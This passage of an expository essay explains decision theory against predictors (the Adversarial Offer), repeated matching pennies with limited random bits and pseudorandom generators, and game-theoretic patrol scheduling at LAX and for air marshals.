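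The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. A CDT buyer always takes one of the boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right with probability ½ + ε, for some small ε, and changes the prize from $3 to X dollars. The buyer thinks the better-looking box is worth at least X/2 dollars, so he buys if X is above 2. The box he buys contains the prize with probability ½ − ε, so she profits on average if (½ − ε)X is below the $1 price. Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) works. With 55% accuracy, she could offer $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose about 5.5 cents on average.

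People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Aaronson wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next and was right 70% to 80% of the time. He couldn't beat it himself even though he knew how it worked, but one student held it to exactly 50%. These programs learn from a player's earlier moves, so a seller meeting a buyer for the first time would need some other evidence. If the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, she can run it to predict its choice.

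In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money, instead of losing only on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday CDT treats that future purchase like any other event, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He pays the 20 cents, though he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

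### Giving the buyer a coin

If the buyer has a coin whose result the seller can't predict, he can buy B1 on heads and B2 on tails. He then picks a full box at least half the time and makes at least 50 cents on average, so an EDT buyer would use the coin.

A CDT buyer values the toss at the average of the two boxes, so, like the traveller in Damascus, he never strictly prefers it to the better box. In the example above, B1 is worth 50 cents and B2 $1.10 after subtracting the price, so the toss is worth 80 cents and he buys B2. He is willing to toss only if the boxes look equally good, but CDT also lets him break such ties alphabetically, which the seller can predict.

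She might also be able to remove the tie by always putting an extra cent in B1. A buyer who thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box would then strictly prefer B1. If he deliberates as Skyrms described, and believes that the seller's forecast follows his inclinations, he could settle at a new balance, about 50.2% inclined towards B1. But he would have to adjust his beliefs to reach it, and standard CDT doesn't tell him to.

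Some CDT buyers toss a coin whenever they are indifferent, and stay indifferent despite the extra cent. The seller can use a version of Nozick's rule against them by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. She may well be able to predict that a buyer will toss the coin, even though she can't predict how it will land. A buyer whose toss she predicts loses his whole dollar if he buys. But a buyer who thinks she expects him to toss may conclude that the boxes are empty and keep his money.

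Oesterheld and Conitzer repair the offer by letting the seller watch the buyer choose. She fills the boxes as usual, based on which box she thinks he will end up with, but removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Because tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, CDT values a random purchase at about minus $1, and the buyer chooses without the coin. He then faces the original offer, where at least one box looks worth 50 cents more than its price, so he buys it.

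They also sketch a scheme in which the seller only predicts, and raises the prize to make up for the buyer's suspicion that the boxes are empty. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that both are empty, he must still give one of them at least a 10% chance of holding money, so a prize above $10 will tempt him. But she profits from a prize that large only if the box he buys contains money less than one time in ten, so predicting slightly better than chance is no longer enough.

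### When no option is ratifiable

Under ratificationism, a choice is acceptable only if it still looks best once the agent knows he will make it. In the original offer, without a coin, none of the three options is acceptable. If the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller can't foresee and whose use she can't penalize, the only acceptable policy is to buy each box half the time, and the buyer profits. If the seller instead leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer's choice will depend on a random device, there is again no acceptable option.

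| If the buyer knows that he will | he expects money in | and would rather |
|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | B2 | buy B2 |
| buy B2 | B1 | buy B1 |
| buy nothing | both boxes | buy either box |
| choose at random | neither box | buy nothing |

Changing the odds doesn't help, because every mixture that sometimes buys a box meets the same empty boxes.

The failure depends on how abruptly the seller reacts. She treats a buyer who always buys B1 quite differently from one who does so 99.9% of the time. If small changes in the buyer's odds changed her behaviour only slightly, Bell and colleagues' result on learning agents would guarantee a ratifiable policy.

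A seller who can only run copies of the buyer can't react so abruptly. Suppose she runs two copies with fresh random numbers. If they make the same choice, she fills the boxes they didn't buy, and if they differ, she fills neither. Consider a buyer who buys each box about 24% of the time and otherwise buys nothing. Each box is then full one time in three and worth exactly its price, so he breaks even and has no reason to change his odds, which makes the policy ratifiable. He would make about 19 cents on average if he bought each box only 10% of the time, but a box would then be worth more than a dollar, and a CDT buyer would want to buy more often.

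### Is the penalty fair?

Many people feel that it is unfair for a predictor to punish randomizing. Neal calls Nozick's restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for any player whose deliberations involve logarithms. A problem can make any decision theory look bad by penalizing the people who use it, but the penalty teaches us nothing about rationality. On this view, a predictor may respond to what the agent does but not to how the agent decides.

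The usual reply is that when an agent can randomize, choosing the odds is part of his behavior. Someone who buys B1 half the time behaves differently from someone who always buys it, and a long enough record of their choices would show the difference. By contrast, two players could take the same boxes equally often even if only one of them used logarithms to decide, so a predictor that rewarded them differently would be basing the reward on their thoughts.

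The reply works for a seller who responds only to the buyer's odds. It works less well for Nozick's note, which concerns conscious randomizing. Two players might both one-box 70% of the time, one by rolling a ten-sided die and the other because his mood varies. Their odds are the same, but only the one with the die forfeits the million. It would be just as arbitrary to punish someone for tossing a coin to decide which box to think about first, if he always bought the same one. The complaint hardly applies when the seller watches the buyer toss a coin and then empties the boxes, because the toss is then an ordinary act that the seller can see and respond to.

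Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that every theory does badly in some problem designed to reward its rivals. They distinguish this from a problem in which the agent hands over money he was free to keep. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can always decline and lose nothing, however the seller treats randomizing. The seller also has a reason to make the offer, since she makes money from it. A buyer who considers the rules unfair still has to decide how to respond to the offer.

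Another objection, that the penalty requires too much knowledge, applies to a seller who can only run copies of the buyer, because no finite number of trial runs can distinguish odds of 100% from odds very close to it. A seller who can read the buyer's program can check whether it ever uses a random number and whether the choice depends on it.

### What a causal theorist can say

Schwarz, who defended CDT against Ahmed's coin, replies to the Adversarial Offer in a similar way. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes by what the buyer believed before deliberating. If an option must instead look best at the moment of choice, the buyer stays undecided, as the traveller did in Damascus. Unless the seller can foresee how his indecision will end, he then makes a profit and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, Schwarz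 finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box. If rationality doesn't settle what to do in that case, paying the 20 cents would be reasonable for someone who expects to foolishly buy a box.

Neal reaches a related conclusion from a different puzzle about Newcomb's predictor, in which players also bet on whether the prediction was right. He imagines a player who can press a button to switch his provisional choice until a clock stops at a moment he can't pinpoint. Each choice makes the other look better, so he keeps pressing, and his final choice is effectively random. Neal argues that forbidding randomization in this puzzle amounts to forbidding CDT. He suggests that the Adversarial Offer might be impossible to set up for the same reason, but leaves the question open.

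This defence works better for people, whose last button press may depend on stray thoughts or an uncomfortable chair, than for programs that the seller can run. A seller who penalizes randomizing also doesn't need to know how the dithering will end. She only has to foresee that the buyer will dither, which she can do from the causal theorist's explanation of why he will.

Other defences change the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might hold several probability distributions at once, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and value each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box then looks like a loss, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution. In the Adversarial Offer, he can even have a reason to choose between the boxes with an unpredictable coin.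 At least one box is always full, so the toss has an expected profit of at least 50 cents on every distribution. If the seller punishes the toss, the buyer goes back to declining. The drawback of this approach is that he may turn down both of two bets when he knows that at least one of them will win.

A causal theorist could also have the buyer choose a whole policy in advance and keep to it. On Monday, refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents to avoid the second, so he won't pay. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus, 2022) makes a similar proposal in answer to a related argument by the philosopher Jack Spencer. It removes the mismatch between how causal theorists value present and future acts. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so one of the boxes still looks like a bargain when the buyer plans on Monday, and he still loses 25 cents on average.

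Oesterheld and Conitzer add that it is unclear when the planning should start. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If he follows the plan he would have made at his first decision, he one-boxes, because on Thursday his plan could still affect the scan. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision comes after the scan and he two-boxes, though having been offered a peppermint shouldn't affect how many boxes he takes.

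Many philosophers want to two-box and still decline offers like the seller's. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer argue that this combination is hard to defend. In the Frustrater, an agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. A reliable predictor has arranged the money so that an agent who takes a box will probably pick the empty one. Since one of the boxes must be worth at least $50 on average, under CDT the agent should take a box rather than the envelope. Borchert and Spencer combine this problem with Newcomb's to challenge people who want to take the envelope in the Frustrater and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Neal points out that the Frustrater has its own version of Nozick's note. Its inventors suggest that mixing might be unwise because the predictor detects and severely punishes it.

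In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explore a way for CDT to one-box. Like Aaronson and Neal, they start from the idea that a player whom the predictor simulates can't tell whether he is the real player or the copy. If he is the copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million, and if he is real, it costs him $1,000. If the two are equally likely, one-boxing has an expected value $499,500 higher than two-boxing, so CDT recommends it. Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to many other problems and prove that, under certain conditions, CDT can endorse a policy that would have been best to adopt in advance.

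Their constructions require the predictor's response to vary continuously with the agent's probabilities, whereas under Nozick's rule the million disappears as soon as p drops below 1. They also require the copies to draw their random numbers independently, a condition that Cooper and colleagues show they can't drop. A seller who runs a copy of the buyer with the buyer's own random seed violates this condition.

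## Repeated matching pennies with too few random bits

A predictor with an agent's program and seed can reproduce every draw. A predictor with only the program may still be able to work out the seed from the agent's play if the seed is short and the game is long. In that case, how much randomness the agent needs depends on how much the predictor can compute.

Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies n times for a dollar a round, and Bob again wins when the coins differ. In the only equilibrium, both toss a fair coin in every round. A fair toss supplies one *random bit*, so each player needs n of them. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) studies what happens when the players have fewer. For example, Alice might have a program that turns only 128 random bits into a thousand plays.

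The analysis at first puts no limit on Bob's computing power. He also knows Alice's program, because equilibrium strategies must be best responses to each other, but he doesn't know her random bits.

### Listing the seeds

Alice's b random bits act as a seed, so there are 2^b possible seeds, and Bob can work out what her program would play for each. In every round, he takes the seeds that fit her play so far, predicts the side that most of them would produce next, and plays the opposite side. After seeing her coin, he rules out the seeds that would have produced the other side.

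Suppose Alice has one random bit for a three-round game. Her program plays heads, tails, tails if the bit is 0, and tails, heads, tails if it is 1. Bob breaks even on average in the first round, but her first coin reveals the bit, so he wins the other two. No other program would do better for her. Bob wins every round in which the two sequences agree, and he learns the bit the first time they differ, so he is uncertain about at most one round.

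With two bits she can choose among four sequences:

| Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | heads | heads | heads |
| 01 | heads | tails | tails |
| 10 | tails | heads | tails |
| 11 | tails | tails | heads |

Each coin is fair, and any two of the three are independent of each other. But the third coin shows heads exactly when the first two match, so Bob breaks even on average over the first two rounds and then wins a dollar in the third. Alice would do worse if she chose her sequences badly. If her four sequences were HHH, HHT, HTH and THH, Bob would be right three times out of four in the first round and would win $1.50 on average over the game.

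In general, Bob wins at least n − b dollars on average, or one dollar for every bit that Alice lacks. The proof adds his winnings to the number of bits he has learned about the seed. If a fraction p of the remaining seeds agree with his prediction, he expects to win 2p − 1 dollars in that round and to learn −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The sum is never less than 1. It is exactly 1 when the seeds split evenly, since he wins nothing on average but learns one bit, and when they all agree, since he wins a dollar but learns nothing. At p = 3/4 he expects 50 cents and about 0.81 bits. Over n rounds the expected total is at least n, and he can learn at most b bits, so he expects to win at least n − b dollars. If Alice stretches 128 bits over 1,000 rounds, he wins at least $872 on average.

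### How far from equilibrium?

If neither player has more than n random bits and at least one has fewer, the game has no Nash equilibrium, but it can still have an approximate one. In a *γ-Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain more than γ per round on average by switching strategies. Budinich and Fortnow prove that, when both players have the same number of bits, such an equilibrium exists if and only if each has at least (1 − γ)n bits.

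With 900 bits each and 1,000 rounds, the players can toss fair coins for the first 900 rounds. For the last 100, Alice always shows heads and Bob alternates between heads and tails. Both break even on average, and either could gain at most $100 by exploiting the other's predictable rounds, which is 10 cents a round over the whole game. These strategies therefore form a 0.1-Nash equilibrium.

If each player has 850 random bits, no 0.1-Nash equilibrium exists. Each player could average at least 15 cents a round by listing the other's seeds, so in such an equilibrium both would have to average at least 5 cents a round, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

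*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the lower bound from coin tosses to *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability in bits that also covers biased choices. A 60:40 coin has an entropy of about 0.97 bits. The paper's theorem guarantees Bob about 3 cents a round against this coin, though he actually wins 20. If Alice were limited to 0.97 bits a round, she would do better to toss a fair coin in 97% of the rounds and be completely predictable in the rest, losing only 3 cents a round. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) studies the same trade-off in other zero-sum games.

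A game without a fixed end can need less randomness if the players care less about later rounds. Suppose the first round is worth a dollar and each later round is worth 90% as much to the players as the one before. If both toss fair coins for the first 44 rounds and play predictably after that, neither can gain more than 10 cents in total by exploiting the other.

### Pseudorandom generators and one-way functions

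Few real opponents could list all the seeds. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds of 128 bits, and a computer checking a trillion per second would need about ten billion billion years. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also consider players limited to *polynomial time*, meaning their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Against such an opponent, Alice can use a *cryptographic pseudorandom generator*. This is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from fair coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator has this property exactly when no polynomial-time algorithm can use the earlier bits of its output to guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. The string that lists the whole numbers in binary passes frequency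 tests, but its next bit is easy to predict from the earlier ones.

Generators of this kind depend on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given the output for a random input, a polynomial-time opponent has only a negligible chance of finding any input that produces it. One candidate is the function that encrypts a fixed message using its input as the key.

Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator built from a one-way function f that never gives two inputs the same output. Alice splits her seed into halves x and y. She applies f to x repeatedly, and after each application she extracts one bit, which is 1 if the number of places where the result and y both have a 1 is odd. She plays these bits in reverse order, so Bob sees the bits from the later applications first and would have to run f backwards to predict the next one.

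With such generators, a seed much shorter than the game is enough. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if one-way functions exist, both players can use as few as n^δ random bits, for any fixed δ above zero, and be very close to equilibrium once n is large enough. With δ = 1/2, a game of a million rounds would take about a thousand bits, although the theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. The proof turns any winning strategy into a test of the generator. If Bob had a fast way to beat Alice's pseudorandom play, someone could simulate his strategy against an unknown string and check whether he won a particular round. He would win half the time against fair coin tosses but noticeably more often against the generator, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

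If one-way functions don't exist, neither do these generators, and a fast opponent can predict any player who relies on a short seed. Hubáček and colleagues show that in this case even a player with n − 1 bits loses a noticeable amount on average. Their opponent plays at random until a prediction algorithm outputs a guess for the next coin, bets on that guess once, and then plays at random again. Its average gain per round is therefore much smaller than an unlimited Bob's. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether a fast opponent could win a constant amount per round. *Shuffling Cards When You Are of Very Little Brain* (Menuhin and Naor, 2025) explains that this is difficult because reconstructing the player's random choices takes more and more computation when the opponent has to repeat it every round.

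Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. In Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?*, the cryptographer Rafael Pass calls the question of their existence the most important problem in cryptography. A proof that P = NP (every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly) would rule them out. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to show that they exist, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on typical inputs. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report speculation about unpublished results, but P versus NP is publicly still open.

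Alice also needs her own generator to be secure, and the existence of one-way functions wouldn't guarantee that. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US security agencies announced on December 2, 2026, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and experts told Geller (2026), for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

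### Paying with computing time

Alice needs even less randomness if she can compute for longer than Bob. Budinich and Fortnow limit Bob's strategies to n^k steps for some fixed k, while Alice may use any polynomial amount of time. They show that she then needs only a constant multiple of log n random bits for an approximate equilibrium, where the constant depends on k.

This takes a different type of generator. A cryptographic generator has to withstand every polynomial-time opponent, including those who run for much longer than it does. Alice's new generator only has to withstand opponents up to a fixed limit, and it may take longer to run than they do. With n = 1,000 and 60 random bits, there are about 10¹⁸ seeds, while an opponent limited to n³ steps can take only 10⁹ steps. This example ignores the theorem's constants, which could be large. If Bob's limit were high enough, he could list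 all the seeds and win nearly every round.

The result also requires a stronger assumption, that besides one-way functions there is a problem that a program can solve in exponential time but no circuit of less than exponential size can. Most complexity theorists find this plausible, but it too is unproved.

### Games that need only one coin

Hubáček and colleagues show that in every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria require randomizing, the randomness a player needs grows at least linearly with the number of rounds. If she needs at least β bits of entropy to play any equilibrium of a single round, she needs at least βn bits to play any equilibrium of n rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, β is about 1.58.

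The reason is that neither player can threaten the other with punishment. A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest average payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In a zero-sum game, this is also her equilibrium payoff. If the players departed from equilibrium play in some round, one of them could profit in that round and then secure her minmax payoff in every later round, so the other could not punish her for it.

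Threats can replace randomness when the players have something to lose. Hubáček and colleagues add two actions, Cooperate and Punish, to matching pennies:

| Alice's action and Bob's action | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Alice plays heads or tails, Bob cooperates | 6 | −3 |
| Both play heads or tails | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 |
| One punishes, the other does anything else | −3 | −3 |
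| Both punish | −4 | −4 |

In a single round, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails by a coin toss. Over n rounds, both players can cooperate until the last round and toss a coin only then. If either player stops cooperating early, the other plays Punish for the rest of the game. Cheating gains a player 3 points immediately, but even in the second-to-last round it also loses them 3, because they get −3 in the last round instead of an average of 0. Each player therefore needs only one random bit, however long the game is.

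The threat is not very credible, since punishing hurts the punisher as much as the cheat. Game theorists often require that a player would want to carry out a threat. Under that requirement, the players in this game must again toss a coin in every round, because a single round has only one equilibrium and they have no better or worse one to switch to. Hubáček and colleagues note that credible threats can work with little randomness in games that have two equilibria, where each player's payoff differs between them.

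Arthaud (2023), in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness*, settled which games need little randomness, a question both earlier papers had left open. Either a repeated game has an equilibrium in which the randomness each player needs stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, or in every equilibrium at least one player needs an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

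Outside zero-sum games, a player who lacks the randomness for equilibrium play isn't always exploitable. Hubáček and colleagues give another version of matching pennies in which every equilibrium requires one random bit per round from each player, but one player has a fixed action that holds the opponent's payoff to zero, even if the opponent predicts it perfectly.

### Keeping the seed secret

In matching pennies, the value of a short seed depends on whether the opponent can recover it. The table shows how much Bob can win on average in 1,000 rounds if he knows how Alice's program or device works.

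| Alice's source of randomness | Bob can't break the generator | Bob can list every seed | Bob has the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure generator with a 128-bit seed | almost nothing | at least $872 | $1,000 |
| Physical device with even odds | $0 | $0 | there is no seed |
| Physical device that shows heads 51% of the time | $20 | $20 | there is no seed |

Learning the seed is usually much easier than breaking a good generator. Bob might find the seed in a log file, or guess it if Alice's program took it from the clock.

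A physical device has no seed to steal, but if Alice records a thousand tosses beforehand and plays from the list, Bob can steal the list and predict her plays. Even without the list, he can learn the device's odds and profit from any bias, as in the last row of the table.

Menuhin and Naor find a similar difference in a card game, where a dealer with little memory draws cards from a pack one by one and a guesser tries to name each card before seeing it. With a well-shuffled pack of 52, a guesser who remembers every card gets about 4.5 right on average. A dealer who can't remember which cards have been drawn has to draw more predictably. If the dealer has no secrets, the guesser can copy the dealer's current state, simulate the next draw many times with fresh random numbers, and name the card that comes up most often. If one-way functions exist, a dealer who keeps a short key secret can hold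 any polynomial-time guesser to almost exactly the score for a fair shuffle.

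## Airport patrols that attackers can watch

Police who guard an airport play a kind of matching pennies against anyone planning an attack. They want to be where the attacker goes, but they have too few officers to be everywhere. The attacker can watch the airport for weeks before choosing a target, so the police have to assume he will learn their habits. They can still hide where they will be on a particular day.

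In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) began scheduling vehicle checkpoints with a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, describe how it works and report that from November 2007 it also assigned bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. The police had asked for randomization. Their earlier checkpoint schedules followed a cycle with some random changes. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, found that those schedules never repeated a checkpoint two days running, so an attacker who saw a checkpoint on Monday could expect that road to be clear on Tuesday.

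A sister program, IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling), does the same job for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on commercial flights. The service began using it on a limited scale in October 2009. Its scheduling problem is much larger, with tens of thousands of flights a day. Marshals also can't take overlapping flights and must return to the city they started from. *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, mentions two later programs. The Transportation Security Administration was evaluating GUARDS at an undisclosed airport, and PROTECT scheduled Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston.

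### How a leader can gain by showing its odds

All these programs treat the police as the leader in a commitment game and the attacker as the follower, who learns the police's odds by watching. In matching pennies, a leader can at best lose nothing by revealing her odds. When the players' interests conflict only in part, she can do better by revealing her odds than by hiding them. Pita and colleagues illustrate this with a small game, in which the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

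| | Follower picks left | Follower picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader picks bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader picks top, which gives her one point more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and picks left, so she gets 2 points. She would much prefer him to pick right, but he does that only if he thinks bottom is likely enough.

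A leader who commits to bottom gets 3, because the follower then picks right. If she commits to tossing a fair coin, left is worth 0.5 to the follower and right is worth 1, so he still picks right and she averages 3.5. More generally, if she picks top with probability p, left is worth p to him and right is worth 2(1 − p), so right is at least as good for him as long as p is no more than 2/3. When he picks right, she averages 3 + p, which reaches about 3.67 at p = 2/3. The follower is indifferent at that point, but game theorists usually assume that he breaks the tie in her favour, because she could lower p slightly to make right strictly better for him.

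The leader gains from randomizing only if she can't back out. Once the follower has settled on right, she would get 4 by playing top every time, and a follower who suspects this picks left. The follower also mustn't see which move she has drawn before he chooses. If he did, he would answer top with left and bottom with right, and the two-thirds mix would earn her only 2.33, so she would do better to play bottom every time.

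### From payoffs to a schedule

ARMOR starts with police experts' estimates of how much each side would gain or lose from an attack on each road or terminal, with and without police there. In an example from Jain and colleagues, if an unguarded target is attacked, the police lose 20 points and the attacker gains 30. If the target is guarded, the police gain 5 and the attacker loses 10. When the police are there with probability c, the attacker's expected gain is 30 − 40c, which is positive only if c is below 3/4. One side's gain doesn't equal the other's loss, partly because even an attacker who fails may value the publicity.

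The experts also list the types of attacker the police might face, each with its own payoffs. They might put the chance that an attacker is a well-financed terrorist at 20% and the chance that he is an amateur at 80%.

The program then searches for the odds that are best for the police. With one type of attacker, a simple method is to go through his possible responses one at a time. For each response, the program finds the best odds for the police among those that make that response the attacker's best choice, and then it keeps the best of these solutions. In the small game above, the leader gets at most 2 from odds that lead the follower to pick left and at most 3.67 from odds that lead him to pick right, so the program would choose the odds that give her 3.67.

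Each added attacker type multiplies the number of combined responses, so four types choosing among eight terminals can respond in 8⁴ = 4,096 ways. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, handles each type separately within one optimization problem, so it does not have to list the combinations. Pita and colleagues timed it on a week of dog-patrol games in which the police had 784 possible assignments. DOBSS solved the games with four attacker types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not finish within 20 minutes when there were more than two types.

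Finally, the program draws a schedule. Suppose the police have two checkpoints to place on three roads, A, B and C, and C matters much less than the others. The best odds might be 70% for A and B, 15% for A and C, and 15% for B and C. For each time slot, the program picks one of these pairs at random using those odds and shows it to the officers on a spreadsheet. The plan still works if an attacker learns the odds, but the day's schedule has to stay secret. The police and the air marshals run the programs on computers without a network connection.

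Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, for example after a tip-off, but doing this often would distort the odds. In the example, officers who always ruled out C would put checkpoints on A and B every time. ARMOR warns officers when they forbid a very likely combination or force a very unlikely one. They can also ask for a new draw, but an officer who kept redrawing until he liked the schedule would unintentionally change the odds. Jain and colleagues report that officers seldom redraw and have chosen not to modify the schedules.

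### One patrol and two terminals

A smaller example shows where the best odds come from. The police have one patrol and two terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the first terminal and 1 at the second. An attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing to him, and the police lose whatever he gains.

If the patrol is at the first terminal with probability q, an attack there is worth 3(1 − q) on average, and an attack on the second is worth q. The attacker picks the larger, so the police want the larger to be as small as possible. That happens when the two are equal, at q = 3/4, and the attacker then gets 0.75 wherever he strikes. (An overseer who can audit only part of an AI system's work has a similar choice to make.)

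| Time the patrol spends at the first terminal | Attacker's gain if he knows the odds | Attacker's gain if he sees the day's draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 |

Guarding each terminal in proportion to its value is right here, but not in general. If there were a third terminal worth 0.5, police using proportional odds would guard the first terminal only two thirds of the time, and an attack there would be worth 1. They would do better to keep the 3:1 split between the first two terminals and never guard the third, because an attack on it brings only 0.5.

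The last column of the table reverses the ranking of the first two policies. An attacker who sees the patrol's location goes to the other terminal, so he gets 1 when the patrol is at the first terminal and 3 when it is at the second. Police who expect this should always keep the patrol at the first terminal.

Fielded systems rest on the assumption that attackers can't do this. An, Kempe and colleagues give the usual reason in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, based on past cases and the advice of security experts. A serious attack takes a lot of preparation, and attackers with limited resources would struggle to prepare a separate plan for every possible deployment and choose among them on the day.

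### When the day's positions leak

An attacker can benefit from learning only part of a patrol schedule. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) study an attacker who finds out whether a single target has a guard that day, either by looking as he approaches or from an insider. He can then infer something about the other targets, because a patrol can't be in two places at once.

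In one example, two patrols protect four targets. If target 1 or 2 is attacked, the police gain 1 point if a patrol is there and lose 2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, they gain 2 or lose 1. Without a leak, the police do best to guard each of the first two targets two thirds of the time and each of the others one third of the time, which gives them an average score of zero whichever target the attacker chooses.

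The police can produce those odds in many ways, and without a leak it makes no difference which they use. If the attacker can see target 1, it makes a large difference:

| Where the police put the two patrols | Police average if the attacker can see target 1 |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | −1.33 |
| All six pairs: 1 and 2 with probability 10/27, 3 and 4 with 1/27, each other pair with 4/27 | −0.89 |
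| One always at target 1; the other at 2 with probability 5/9, at 3 with 2/9, at 4 with 2/9 | −0.33 |

Under the first plan, an attacker who sees a patrol at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded. The second plan keeps each target's odds of being patrolled the same, but an attacker who sees a patrol at target 1 learns less about where the other one is. The third plan, which Xu and colleagues prove is the best, changes those odds. It always puts a patrol at target 1, the place the attacker can see, and randomizes everywhere else, so he learns nothing by looking.

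Xu and colleagues then calculated how much the police would lose from a leak, compared with their payoff without one. They used payoffs from the LAX checkpoint problem, simplified to a zero-sum game with a single terrorist attacker, and simulated games with 20 targets and 10 patrols. The best plan for a leak lost about 65% as much as the usual method on the LAX payoffs and about half as much in the simulated games. The losses were greater when the attacker could choose which target to watch than when chance decided it.

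Some of the damage comes from how the usual method turns odds into schedules. It can produce the right odds using at most 21 of the 184,756 ways to place 10 patrols among 20 targets, so an attacker who sees one guarded target can rule out many of the combinations in use. A simple remedy is to shuffle the list of targets before each draw, which keeps the odds for each target but spreads the draws over far more combinations. This was almost as good as the best plan when any target might leak, and it ran within seconds, while finding the best plan took about three minutes per simulated game. Calculations of this kind can't show how often positions leak at real airports.

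Seeing a patrol doesn't always help an attacker. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) compares uniformed with undercover patrols around a site. The defender can space uniformed patrols at random so that they detect an attacker as often as undercover ones would, even if he waits for a patrol to pass. Xu and colleagues note that research on moving patrols usually assumes that an attack takes time, so the next patrol may interrupt it, but in their own model the attack is over at once.

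### If nobody is watching

Attackers may also know less than the police assume. Surveillance takes resources and is risky, and air marshals in plain clothes are hard to observe. If the attacker never learns the odds, he and the police are effectively choosing at the same time, and the commitment that works best against an informed attacker could be a mistake. In the small game above, a follower who can't see the leader's odds expects her to play top, so he picks left. If she kept to her two-thirds mix, she would average 1.67 instead of the 2 she would get by playing top.

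Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, prove that police don't face this dilemma in a large class of patrol problems. They assume that the attacker strikes one target, that guarding a target helps the police and hurts him if he strikes there, and that a patrol able to cover a group of targets can cover any part of the group instead. Under these conditions, every best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy, so the police can use it without knowing whether anyone is watching. If the attacker isn't watching and plays his own equilibrium strategy, the commitment is a best response to him. LAX meets the last condition because each checkpoint or dog covers only one place.

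The proof first shows that the equilibrium strategies of the police are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, as in a zero-sum game. If the best commitment left him with more than this minimum, the police could put more guards on all his favourite targets while keeping them his favourites. The police would then be better off whichever one he attacked, so the original commitment couldn't have been the best. The condition about parts of groups matters because the police must be able to adjust the coverage of one target without changing the others.

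Air marshals don't meet that condition because they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one marshal, who can cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4.

| Flight attacked | Attacker's payoff with / without a marshal | Marshal service's payoff with / without a marshal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 5 | 10 / 9 |
| 2 | 3 / 4 | −2 / −3 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

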